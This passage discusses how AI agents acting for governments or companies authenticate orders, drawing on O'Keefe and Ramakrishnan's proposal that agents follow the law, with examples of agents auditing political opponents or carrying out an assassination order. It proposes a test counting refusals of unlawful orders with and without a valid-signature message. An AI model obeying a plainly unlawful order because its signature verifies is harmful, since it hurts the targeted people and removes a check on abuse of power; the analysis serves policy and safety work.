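If an agent requires a valid signature and an attested office before acting on an order, only a few people can command it, and each order leaves a record of who signed it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan worry that AI agents at a tax agency could pick political opponents for audits without leaving any trace of a conscious decision. If the agents started such audits only on signed instructions, there would be a record of who decided to order them.

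O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's most extreme example is a hypothetical from Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders a military unit to assassinate a rival. They point out that human soldiers have a legal duty to refuse and can be punished if they don't, while AI agents can't be meaningfully punished. If the unit consisted of AI agents, the president's signature would verify and his office would not be in doubt. Better authentication would only make a loyal agent more certain that the order came from its commander.

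To ensure that the government's AI agents would refuse such an order, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund the agents only if the government first shows, by a specified test, that they follow the law. They are less definite about private companies, where they think lawsuits and law enforcement can largely ensure that agents follow the law. But fear of liability gives the operator of a cloud company's agent little reason to question an order whose signature verifies.

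The disagreement is therefore about what happens after an order passes authentication. If the order then goes to a legal check, authentication can hardly make things worse. If there is no further check, a corrupt official with a genuine key is more likely to succeed than without authentication, because nobody examines the order itself. An eight-hour deadline pushes companies towards skipping the legal check, and so does any screen that shows a reviewer a green tick.

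Developers could measure how much an agent's willingness to follow an unlawful order depends on being told that the signature is valid. They could give the agent the same plainly unlawful order many times, half the time with a true message that the signature is valid, and count the refusals. If the agent refused less often when it saw the message, it would be safer to have a separate program check whether the order is authentic and have the agent judge its legality without seeing the result.
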